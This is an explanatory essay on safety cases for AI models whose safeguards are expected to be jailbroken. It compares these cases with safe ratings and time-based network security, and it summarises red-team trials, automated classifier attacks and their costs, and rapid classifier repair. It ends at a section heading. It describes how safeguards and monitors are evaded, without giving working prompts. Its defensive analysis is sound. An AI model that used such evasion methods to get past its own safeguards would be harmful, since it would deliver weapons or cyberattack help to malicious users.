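# Deployment safety arguments that assume safeguards will eventually be broken

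## What a safety case is, and why some assume broken safeguards

Companies that sell access to large AI models train them to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. Some users get past both. If a determined user will eventually succeed, what can justify releasing the model?

The companies themselves expect these safeguards to fail. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock one particular behaviour, but a *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works for most of the dangerous requests in a whole domain, such as cyberattacks. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can yet make a model perfectly resistant, and that universal jailbreaks will probably be found eventually. Testers had found none for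 Fable 5, its new public model, in thousands of hours of trying.

An attacker who gets a dangerous reply from a model may still need weeks of its help to do serious harm. In that time, the company can notice the attack, close the account and repair the weakness. The company has to argue that this is enough, and engineers in other fields already have a form for such arguments.

### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

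Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill people or destroy a lot of property. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The wording closely follows a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, quoted when it explained why AI developers might build safety cases too. Because a safety case covers only a given application and environment, a case for a chat service whose owner keeps logs and can close accounts does not carry over to the same model deployed without those controls.

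AISI says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the evidence to the claim. The top-level claim is usually too broad to test, so the author repeatedly breaks it into sub-claims until each is specific enough to check directly against evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) adds a place for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

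A worked example comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their top claim is that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of some class of large-scale harm above a set threshold. Under it stand three sub-claims:

- The only way the assistant could raise that risk is by helping novices along one particular route to the harm.
- As long as the safeguards stay in place and the company follows its own procedures, the risk along that route stays under the threshold.
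- The safeguards will in fact stay in place and keep working.

The evidence for the sub-claim about novices is experts' interpretation of tests of the model's capabilities. If a critic showed that the assistant also helps trained professionals, that would be a defeater for the sub-claim, and the top claim would lose one of its supports.

### Three arguments for releasing a model

The simplest argument, called an inability argument, is that the model cannot help with the harm. The 2024 template makes one for cyberattacks. Such an argument depends on *uplift*, meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Uplift varies with the other tools available. In a July 2026 post on grading jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but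 the same finding gives no uplift today because every scanner detects it.

Where an inability argument holds, jailbreaks hardly matter, since a model that cannot help is no more useful with its safeguards off. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that the argument would work only until models crossed dangerous capability thresholds. The leading models have now done so in some domains. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three new models as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. It still places them below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so something like an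 inability argument survives there. OpenAI went further in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* (2026) put its next model, Astra, at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A company in that position can argue instead that its safeguards keep attackers out. This argument relies on *input-level safeguards*, which are measures that try to stop a dangerous request from getting an answer. The term is used a little loosely here to include filters on the answer itself. The company usually claims that getting past these safeguards takes too much time, not that it is impossible. The *evasion cost* is the time an attacker must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of requests answered. If it exceeds the time the model would save, the attacker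 has little reason to bother. To estimate it, a company engages a *red team*, people who attack the system to find its weaknesses before others do.

But the effort needed to evade safeguards can fall sharply after release. Clymer and colleagues point out that many more people then look for jailbreaks than any red team could include, and they share what they find. The first person to discover a universal jailbreak may have spent months on it, while the next copies it from a forum. Evasion doesn't always take much effort at the start, either. Bengio and colleagues report that, in developers' own figures for one family of attacks, attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time.

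The remaining argument is that some attackers will bypass the safeguards, but the company will stop them in time. It depends on three durations. *Harm time* runs from the first successful bypass until the attacker has had enough help to do serious harm. *Detection time* runs from the start of the attack until the company notices it, and *response time* runs from then until the company has stopped it. Roughly, detection time plus response time must be shorter than harm time.

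That can work only if the harm takes a while. OpenAI argues that it does in cybersecurity and biology, because severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and an attacker who completes one still faces barriers at the rest. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of case is hard to make where a few requests are enough for significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. This looks like the main limit of the approach. Better monitoring does not remove it, because a user who needs only one answer has it before anyone reads the log.

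Companies generally combine the two arguments. Anthropic's stated plan for Fable 5 was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor closely enough to shut down the ones that still worked. Using several protective layers like this, so that one failure does not defeat them all, is called *defence in depth*. It is sensible engineering, but it makes it easy to lose track of which layer the argument for release depends on. One way to find out is to suppose that a universal jailbreak appears online tomorrow. If the case for keeping the model available would then fail, it depended on keeping attackers out, even if it also described monitoring at length.

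AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also mentions hardening society against the harm itself, for instance by making critical infrastructure more difficult to hack. This approach does not depend on the developer's safeguards.

### One request, from prompt to police

Suppose a user asks a hosted model, which runs on the company's own computers, to write ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment to unlock them.

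The first safeguard is *refusal training*, which happens before the user types anything. The developer shows the model examples of requests to decline and rewards it for declining them. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of current practice by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, this training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability. The model can still write the program, and a user who rephrases the request or splits it into innocent-looking steps may get it to do so.

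The request passes through an *input classifier* before it reaches the model. A classifier is an automated system, often a smaller AI model, that labels a request, answer or conversation as harmful or harmless. If it labels the request harmful, the request never reaches the model. Once the model starts to answer, an *output classifier* checks the answer, and some versions can stop it partway through. These systems must be fast because the user is waiting, and they must use little compute because they process so much text. Anthropic says in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its classifiers must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Classifiers must also avoid disrupting ordinary users, so the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags, limits how strict live blocking can be.

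Suppose the user finds a jailbreak and gets the ransomware. The exchange is now in the company's logs. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks after they happened, though this lost it some customer goodwill. *Offline monitoring* means checking conversations after they happen, with slower and stronger methods than live blocking allows. One method that Anthropic describes summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, which reveals misuse that looks harmless one message at a time.

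OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff review what its monitoring flags because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. The staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's pattern of behaviour over time. If they find a serious violation, the company revokes the user's access. If they see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police.

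The jailbreak has beaten some of these steps and left others standing.

| Step | Once the jailbreak has worked |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Beaten |
| Input classifier | Beaten |
| Output classifier | Beaten |
| Logging | Still works |
| Offline monitoring | Still works, unless the jailbreak also disguises the conversation from a slower check |
| Human review | Still works, on whatever the monitoring flags |
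| Account action | Still works, until the user opens another account |
| Referral to police | Still works, if the company can tell them who the user is |

The top half of the table slightly understates how well the safeguards work. Few attackers succeed on their first attempt, and failed attempts can expose them before they do. In the design that Clymer and colleagues describe, the classifiers log every request they block, and users who keep making suspicious requests face suspension and then a ban. The bottom half probably overstates the protection, because its rows depend on one another. If the offline monitoring misses a conversation, no reviewer reads it and nobody closes the account.

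### Acting on the user and acting on the technique

Once a company knows of a breach it can do something about the person, or about the method the person used.

Acting on the user means suspending the account, banning it or reporting its owner. Milder measures include the warnings and limits on access listed in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, which users can appeal. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A *rate limit* caps how much any user may do in a given period, whether or not they are under suspicion. This lengthens the harm time for an attacker who needs hundreds of answers.

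All of these are weak if a banned user can return in five minutes under another name. Clymer and colleagues' design therefore includes an *identity check*, or know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires the company to verify who a customer is. OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones.

Acting on the technique means changing the system so that the jailbreak stops working for everybody. The usual repair is to retrain a classifier on examples of it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The change also caused more false alarms during routine coding. If no repair is ready, a company can limit who may use the model or, at the extreme, withdraw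 it.

Banning an attacker doesn't stop anyone else who has the jailbreak from using it. Repairing the safeguard stops everyone from using that jailbreak, including attackers the company never noticed, but the original attacker keeps the answers already collected and can look for another jailbreak. The company must detect someone's misuse before it can ban them, but a repair can begin with a researcher's report before any misuse has occurred, which is why companies pay for such reports.

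Both responses are possible only because the developer hosts the model, so every request passes through its computers. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it on other computers, where the developer has no logs to search or accounts to close.

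## How safes and computer networks are protected after a break-in begins

A company that hosts a model and expects some users to get past its safeguards is in much the same position as a jeweller who knows that a burglar with good tools can open the safe. The safe can still protect the jewels if opening it takes long enough for someone to arrive and stop the burglar.

### Safes rated in minutes

No safe is impenetrable. As Blaze explains in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004), safes differ in how long they resist attack, what resources the attacker needs and what evidence the attack leaves. The usual American ratings come from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organisation, and two common ones are TL-15 and TL-30. TL stands for "tool", according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store, and the number is how many minutes the safe must resist, counting only the time when a tool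 is touching it.

The test gives attackers advantages that a real burglar lacks. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes two skilled testers who have the manufacturer's drawings and a fixed list of tools, including carbide drills up to half an inch across. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches, barely enough for a hand. For TL-30 they also get cutting wheels and power saws. A real burglar has no drawings and often stops to change tools or listen for footsteps, so a break-in that takes 15 minutes in the laboratory can take much longer in a shop at night. Blaze notes that even a government container rated at zero minutes against force may take an hour or more to open in the field.

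A rating covers only the attack that the testers tried. UL (2009) defines TL-15 and TL-30 by attacks on the door and front face, so a buyer worried about the back and sides needs a class marked X6. The rating is also not a guaranteed minimum, because someone may invent a better tool after the test. Blaze calls the assumption that nobody will "perhaps tenuous".

A safe that can resist a burglar for 15 minutes gives little protection if the shop stays empty until morning, because the burglar can keep working. The rating becomes useful when an alarm brings help within that time. US rules for storing secret documents pair the container with a response in this way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.43 Storage* requires an agency that keeps Top Secret papers in an approved container to add one of three further controls, one of which is an alarm that guards answer within 15 minutes. The limit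 falls to five minutes if the papers are in an open storage area with no layered security around it, where the barrier is weaker.

### Schwartau's rule

The security writer Winn Schwartau applied the same reasoning to computer networks. Schwartau (1999), in *Time Based Security*, attacked what he called "fortress mentality", the belief that high enough walls will keep attackers out. His alternative is a comparison of times, which Schwartau writes as:

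P > D + R

P is protection time, or how long the barrier delays the attacker. D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to react and stop it. If P is greater than D + R, help arrives before the attacker gets through the barrier.

Suppose a jeweller owns a TL-30 safe, which holds for 30 minutes. A vibration sensor goes off one minute after the drilling starts, the alarm company takes two minutes to check that the alarm is real, and guards arrive 15 minutes later. Detection and reaction take 18 minutes in all, so the guards arrive 12 minutes before the burglars would have opened the safe. If the jeweller had bought a TL-15 safe, the burglars would have opened it three minutes before the guards arrived.

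If the jeweller goes back to the TL-30 safe but replaces the vibration sensor with a switch that trips when the door opens, the break-in is detected only after 30 minutes. Checking the alarm and travelling to the shop still take 17 minutes, so help arrives after 47 minutes, and the burglars have 17 minutes alone with an open safe. The steel is as thick as before, but it adds nothing to the jeweller's security because the alarm starts only after the steel has failed.

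Schwartau argued that nobody could measure how long a network's defences would hold against a new attack, so the cautious course was to set that time, P, to zero. The attacker's time inside, called exposure, is then the detection time plus the response time (E = D + R). In his example, a shop window breaks at the first hammer blow. The alarm goes off within a second and the police take two minutes to arrive, so the owner should ask how much a robber can carry off in 121 seconds.

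In Schwartau's network example, the system is exposed for 9 minutes and 10 seconds. The software takes 10 seconds to detect the attack. Notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes five, and fixing the problem takes two, so nearly all of the exposure comes from human delay. Schwartau thought reaction was the most critical part of security and the part companies most neglected. He had seen some companies come almost to a halt during an attack because they had no policy for what to do.

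### Two clocks for a jailbroken model

Someone attacking an AI model has to find a jailbreak before using it. The search resembles the drilling, and it counts as protection only if the provider can see the attempts, as the vibration sensor could detect the drill. Attempts on the provider's own service leave blocked requests in its logs. But an attacker can practise on a downloaded model with similar training, or copy a finished jailbreak from a forum, and then the provider sees nothing until the jailbreak works.

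Blaze points out that a trained person can quietly open the combination locks on many strong commercial safes by carefully turning the dial and noting small irregularities. This leaves no trace, and the burglar can spread the work over several visits. Drill resistance and sensors that listen for drills don't protect against this method.

For AI, Schwartau's rule becomes:

visible attempt time + harm time > detection time + response time

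Detection time starts with the first request that the provider could have noticed. If the attacker developed the jailbreak where the provider couldn't see it, the first term is zero, leaving only harm time on that side.

Suppose an attacker needs 20 days of a jailbroken model's help to do serious harm. The provider notices after six days and takes one more to review the case and close the account. If that ends the attack, the defence succeeds, because the attacker has had only seven days of help. But if the attacker opens a new account the same evening and carries on unnoticed, the attack can continue until the provider repairs the weakness. If the repair comes 17 days after detection, the attacker has had 23 days of help and the defence has failed.

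If the attacker had first spent five days making failed attempts on the provider's own service, and the provider had noticed six days after the first attempt, the same repair would have come in time. Counting from that first visible attempt, the attacker would have needed 25 days and the defence 23. These figures are invented, but testers have timed both jailbreaks and repairs on real models. Clymer and colleagues use a one-month grace period in their example safety case.

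Exposure also matters, because a model's help usually arrives a little at a time. If those 20 days represent 800 useful answers at 40 a day, a rate limit of 10 a day extends the harm time to 80 days, and the 23-day defence easily succeeds. But an attacker with four accounts can still get 40 answers a day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the provider can tell that the accounts belong to one person.

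### How long network intruders go unnoticed

Official US security guidance has adopted much of Schwartau's pessimism. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the standards agency NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) observe that when a network's defence is built around its perimeter, an attacker who gets through can move freely inside. A "zero trust" design therefore assumes that an attacker is already present. It gives users and programs access only to what they need, and keeps checking their identity.

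The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) lists "assume breach" among its guiding principles and tells organisations to log and inspect activity continuously and to prepare for rapid response and recovery. It also describes zero trust as an addition to perimeter defences. An organisation that assumes a breach still has good reason to keep its firewall, just as an AI company that expects jailbreaks still has good reason to make them difficult.

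The best-known figures on how quickly defenders notice a breach come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google that investigates break-ins. Mandiant measures *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is in a network before someone detects the intrusion. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the attacks it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 16 days in 2022 and 10 in 2023 (Mandiant, 2025). Intruders who want to stay hidden remain undetected for much longer, with a 2025 median of 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT workers.

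Often it is not the victim who notices:

| Who first revealed the intrusion in 2025 | All Mandiant investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

CSO Online's *Faster attacks and 'recovery denial' ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports, from the same data, that organisations took a median of nine days to learn of an intruder when they found it themselves, and 25 days when an outsider told them. An AI provider that waits for the police or another company to report misuse should expect detection to take a long time.

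These figures draw on more than 500,000 hours of investigation, but they cover only break-ins that somebody discovered and Mandiant then investigated. Leaving out undiscovered intrusions probably makes the reported dwell time too short. The figures also leave out most small incidents that a company caught and cleaned up in an hour, which tends to make the reported time too long.

Median dwell time also makes defenders look better at detection than they are, because it includes ransomware cases. In those cases a ransom note can count as detection, even though the attacker sends it only after finishing the attack, to demand payment. Someone using a chatbot to plan an attack has no similar reason to alert anyone.

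Even if the median of 14 days is accurate, half the intruders went undetected for at least that long. In the 20-day example, a typical case would leave six days to respond, and a typical espionage case would be detected too late. A safety case needs a figure for slow detections because they are the most likely to end in harm.

Investigators need old logs to work out how a long intrusion began. Mandiant found that intrusions using one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, so organisations that kept logs for the standard 90 days could no longer see how the intruder got in. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for only 30 days. That may be long enough to study a newly reported jailbreak, but it would not be enough to reconstruct an attack that went unnoticed for months, unless the company had already flagged and saved the early conversations.

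Attackers can also shorten the time defenders have to respond. Many criminals specialise in getting into networks and then pass the access to another group, which does the serious damage. Mandiant puts the median time between entry and hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. A defender who leaves a minor alert for a few hours will now often be too late to stop the hand-off. Harm time for AI misuse could fall similarly, for instance if attackers began to pool the answers they had collected, so an estimate made at release may be wrong a year later.

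### Layers that fail together

In defence in depth, the miss rates of the layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that beats the first layer is no more likely than any other to beat the second. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

The general formula is:

chance of missing an attack = chance that layer 1 misses it × chance that layer 2 misses it, given that layer 1 has

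If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, ten out of 1,000 attacks get through both. If every attack that beats the first layer also beats the second, 100 get through, and the second layer adds nothing. If half of them also beat the second, 50 get through, five times as many as with independent layers. Testing each layer separately would show a 10% miss rate in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to run the same attacks against both layers and count how many beat both.

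Some safes contain relockers, hidden devices that jam the bolts when they detect an attack. Blaze says a burglar can predict where they are in mass-produced models and avoid them. Some high-end safes have relockers in random positions, so knowing where they are in one safe does not help a burglar find them in another. A common weakness of alarms, Schwartau notes, is that a burglar may cut the line that calls for help, so nobody comes even though the sensor still works.

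AI safeguards are likely to have more in common than a steel door and an alarm do. An input classifier, an output classifier and an offline monitor may all be language models trained on similar examples, and all of them read the same conversation. A request for a dangerous recipe, disguised well enough as routine coursework, could fool all three. A check on something other than the text, such as whether the account's payment card also belongs to a banned user, should fail for different reasons, so it should add more protection than another text check with the same miss rate.

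Attackers can also try again after failing. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Defenders hope the failures attract attention. Suppose each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of getting the user permanently banned. On each try, the chance of success is then 1% and the chance of a ban is just under 5%, so the attacker gets through before being banned about 17% of the time. That is much lower than 63% but still much higher than 1%, and it assumes that the defender can see the attempts and that the ban keeps the person out.

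### Where the comparison breaks down

A burglar has to stay at the safe until it opens, so the burglary ends when the guards arrive. A person misusing a model does most of the work elsewhere, and after a ban may be able to finish with the answers they have already collected. The response therefore has to come before the attacker has enough help, and that point is harder to see than the opening of a safe.

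Detection also differs. Many network intruders hide on equipment that records little, and some erase the logs. An AI provider usually has the evidence, because its logs contain every word a jailbreak user types and the user cannot delete them. But the provider still has to work out what the evidence means. A drill against a safe at three in the morning is hard to misread, while a question about viruses may come from a student.

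Safe ratings also depend on tools improving slowly. A burglar who reads about a new drilling method still has to buy the drill and learn to use it, whereas a copied jailbreak works at once. A figure such as "40 hours to jailbreak" is therefore closer to the time needed to invent a new drill than to a TL rating.

Jailbreaks are also harder to repair than software flaws. A software flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, so a programmer can find and correct them, then check that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model has learned from a huge number of examples, so there is no faulty line to correct. A classifier retrained to detect the jailbreak may still miss reworded versions, and one strict enough to catch them will block more innocent users.

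Software repair can be slow. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, about seven days before its patch was released. Each customer then has to install the patch. An AI provider can protect all its users at once by updating its own servers. It can probably deliver a repair faster than most software companies, but it has less reason to be confident that the repair is complete.

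## Tests of how long safeguards hold and how fast they are repaired

AI developers estimate how much effort it takes to evade their safeguards by timing skilled attackers, much as UL rates safes. They have also measured how quickly they can repair a safeguard once they have an example of the jailbreak that beat it. Neither kind of test measures how long a jailbreak goes unnoticed.

### Anthropic's first trials

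The best-documented trials tested Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for stopping its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic has Claude write many sample requests and answers, both allowed and prohibited, then trains an input classifier and an output classifier on them.

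Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial in which the company invited 405 people to take part. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. The system they tested wasn't practical to deploy because it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power.

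In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone try for a week to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. 339 people got past the first question, and Anthropic estimated that they spent 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, after at least 33 hours of work each and 50 on average. Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. Another was borderline, partly because the attacker had to feed in parts of the last answer.

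The success rate of about 1% (4 of 339 people) is a poor estimate of a determined attacker's chances. The average participant spent about 11 hours, a third of the time the fastest successful participant needed, so most of the others probably stopped long before they had a fair chance. Nobody knows how many would have succeeded if they had all continued for 50 hours.

The number of attackers also matters, as Clymer and colleagues warned. One person working evenings might need several weeks to put in 50 hours, but when hundreds of people tried at once, the first success came on the sixth day.

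The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal of the invited trial, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. His criticism is fair if one or two answers can do harm. Anthropic chose the goal because it expects a novice building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The trials therefore suit a safety case about long projects, but they are much less reassuring about short ones, since 339 people got at least one answer.

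### How Anthropic scored the answers

A reply that got past the classifiers could still be vague or wrong, so Claude graded each attacker's answer against a rubric. Anthropic built the rubric from details, such as a particular temperature, that kept recurring in answers from a model with no safeguards. On the first question, the unguarded model's answers scored 6.8 on average, and an attacker needed 4 to pass.

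Anthropic argues that jailbreaks usually make a model less useful, and it points out that the winning answers scored lower than the unguarded ones. This was true for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the winning answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. The comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly concedes, because attackers moved on as soon as an answer passed and had no reason to improve it.

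Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions without a jailbreak and then with each of two jailbreaks of the kind that beat the older classifiers. Its accuracy was 74% without a jailbreak, 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker using either would get less accurate answers. But the gap between 32% and 49% suggests that attackers who keep looking can find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less, and Cunningham and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

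The grader also gave participants immediate feedback on whether an answer contained enough correct detail, and the winners needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. A real attacker trying to make a weapon would lack this feedback and could check an answer only by following it, which is slow and may be dangerous.

### From the trial to the product

Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deploys may be weaker than those in the trials. The deployed classifiers are smaller and set to a lower false positive rate, so they let more doubtful requests through. A real attacker may also need answers that are easier to extract than those to the eight questions in the challenge. And in early 2025, few people had practised attacking this sort of defence.

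Some differences between the challenge and a real service favour the company. Anthropic did not change the classifiers throughout the week of the challenge so that people could keep working on the same target. On a real service, it could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and repair the weakness they were exploiting.

Further testing after the challenge found two broad families of attack that the classifiers missed, largely because they checked requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which checks each answer together with its request. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run. They cut the cost by adding a cheap first stage that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal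 activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system refuses 0.05% of traffic.

For each version, they counted "high-risk" weaknesses, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries | Running cost (older system = 100) |
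|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last row depends on a single event. If the final version were no stronger than the older one, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation also treats the queries as independent, although attackers learn from earlier attempts.

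Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours, longer than the fastest such discovery against any other version. Participants in the bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore good evidence of what its participants can do, but weaker evidence of what a well-funded team could do.

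### What government testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have been the most persistent outside testers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its testers have found universal jailbreaks for every system they have examined. For two leading systems released six months apart, it reports how much expert time was needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

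That is roughly a fortyfold improvement, but only for one kind of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that safeguards held for about five hours against biological requests and 10 minutes against other harmful requests. Developers have put their best defences around biology, where they disrupt fewer innocent uses. Cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions, has received more attention since. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team, which Davies leads, took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT.

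UK AISI found that models' capability, as measured by a science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes most of the differences in resistance to how much work companies put into their defences.

Seven hours is much less than the 33 that the fastest public challenger needed, but the system UK AISI tested was not necessarily weaker. The institute's testers are professionals, and companies give them help that no criminal gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers unprotected versions of its models, documents describing the safeguards and their known weaknesses, and live access to the scores its classifiers assign. With those scores, a tester can tell whether a failed attempt came close to working. These conditions are more like UL's test, in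 which the testers have the manufacturer's drawings, than like a burglary.

Companies also remove account bans for some tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company switched off bans for the British testers so they could keep going. Towards the end of several months of attacks and repairs, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to beat the full set of safeguards, and they set off many warnings while developing those techniques. OpenAI concludes that monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker doing the same and led to a ban. That is plausible, but the test could not confirm it because bans were switched off.

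UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, makes it look even more important that developers can see attempts. It describes a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier on GPT-5. Against Anthropic's system, the attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, more than twice the number of chat exchanges in the public challenge. The attack was cheap to run but required expertise. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help.

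A classifier that judges one exchange at a time has little defence against this sort of attack, so the institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. The 660,000 queries that would defeat the classifier should be noticeable in a company's logs if the company monitors them and the attacker has not split the queries among too many accounts. Using the finished jailbreak takes far fewer queries, so a company that missed the preparation may find the jailbreak's use much harder to detect.

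### A jailbreak for $58

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are among the best defended, so their figures do not show how well other developers' safeguards hold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four flagship models in July 2026 with combinations of techniques that were mostly already public. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon.

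Of 1,000 combinations chosen at random, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated average cost of finding one was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of 500 combinations chosen by experts, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None worked on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

The last result calls for caution because Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to a model's replies, as UK AISI's automated attack does. A model that resists every fixed attack on their list may still be broken by an adaptive one. This gap does not affect the results for Grok and Gemini, since fixed attacks already worked on them. An attacker who fails against one company's model can try another's, and no company can prevent that by improving its own safeguards.

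Companies now automate much of the search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. It says it also reproduces each jailbreak that people report, repairs the weakness and tests again. Its next model, Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates reflect only the models' own training, before any classifier screens the requests.

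### Repairing a classifier from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, began from a discouraging record. Attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of their release. They proposed that developers put more effort into watching for new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly, instead of trying to build a defence that never fails. Their most effective method has four steps:

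1. **Observe.** The company finds at least one example of a jailbreak that worked.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model summarises how the example works, then writes new versions in the same style for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this *jailbreak proliferation*, and they generated 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak.
3. **Retrain.** The company trains its input classifier further on the original example, the variants and a collection of ordinary harmless requests.
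4. **Recalibrate.** The company adjusts the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request, so that the overall refusal rate stays where it was.

Without the last step, a classifier could pass the test just by blocking more requests of every kind. Suppose it blocks one harmless request in 1,000 before retraining and three in 1,000 afterwards. Raising the threshold until it again blocks one in 1,000 shows whether it has learned to recognise the jailbreak.

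Peng and colleagues tested the method on six jailbreak strategies and three language models that are now old. After the classifier had seen one example of each strategy, new attacks using those strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Attacks using unseen modifications of those strategies succeeded less than 1/15 as often. If 480 in 1,000 attacks had originally worked, about two would work after the repair, or about 32 if the attackers had modified their strategy. Generating more variants helped a lot, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

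These results are impressive for so little evidence. But every modified attack belonged to one of the six strategies the classifier had seen, so the figure of 15 does not apply to a new kind of jailbreak. Peng and colleagues also prepared the modified attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would try the repaired classifier, see what it blocked and change the attack again.

### From a new classifier to a working repair

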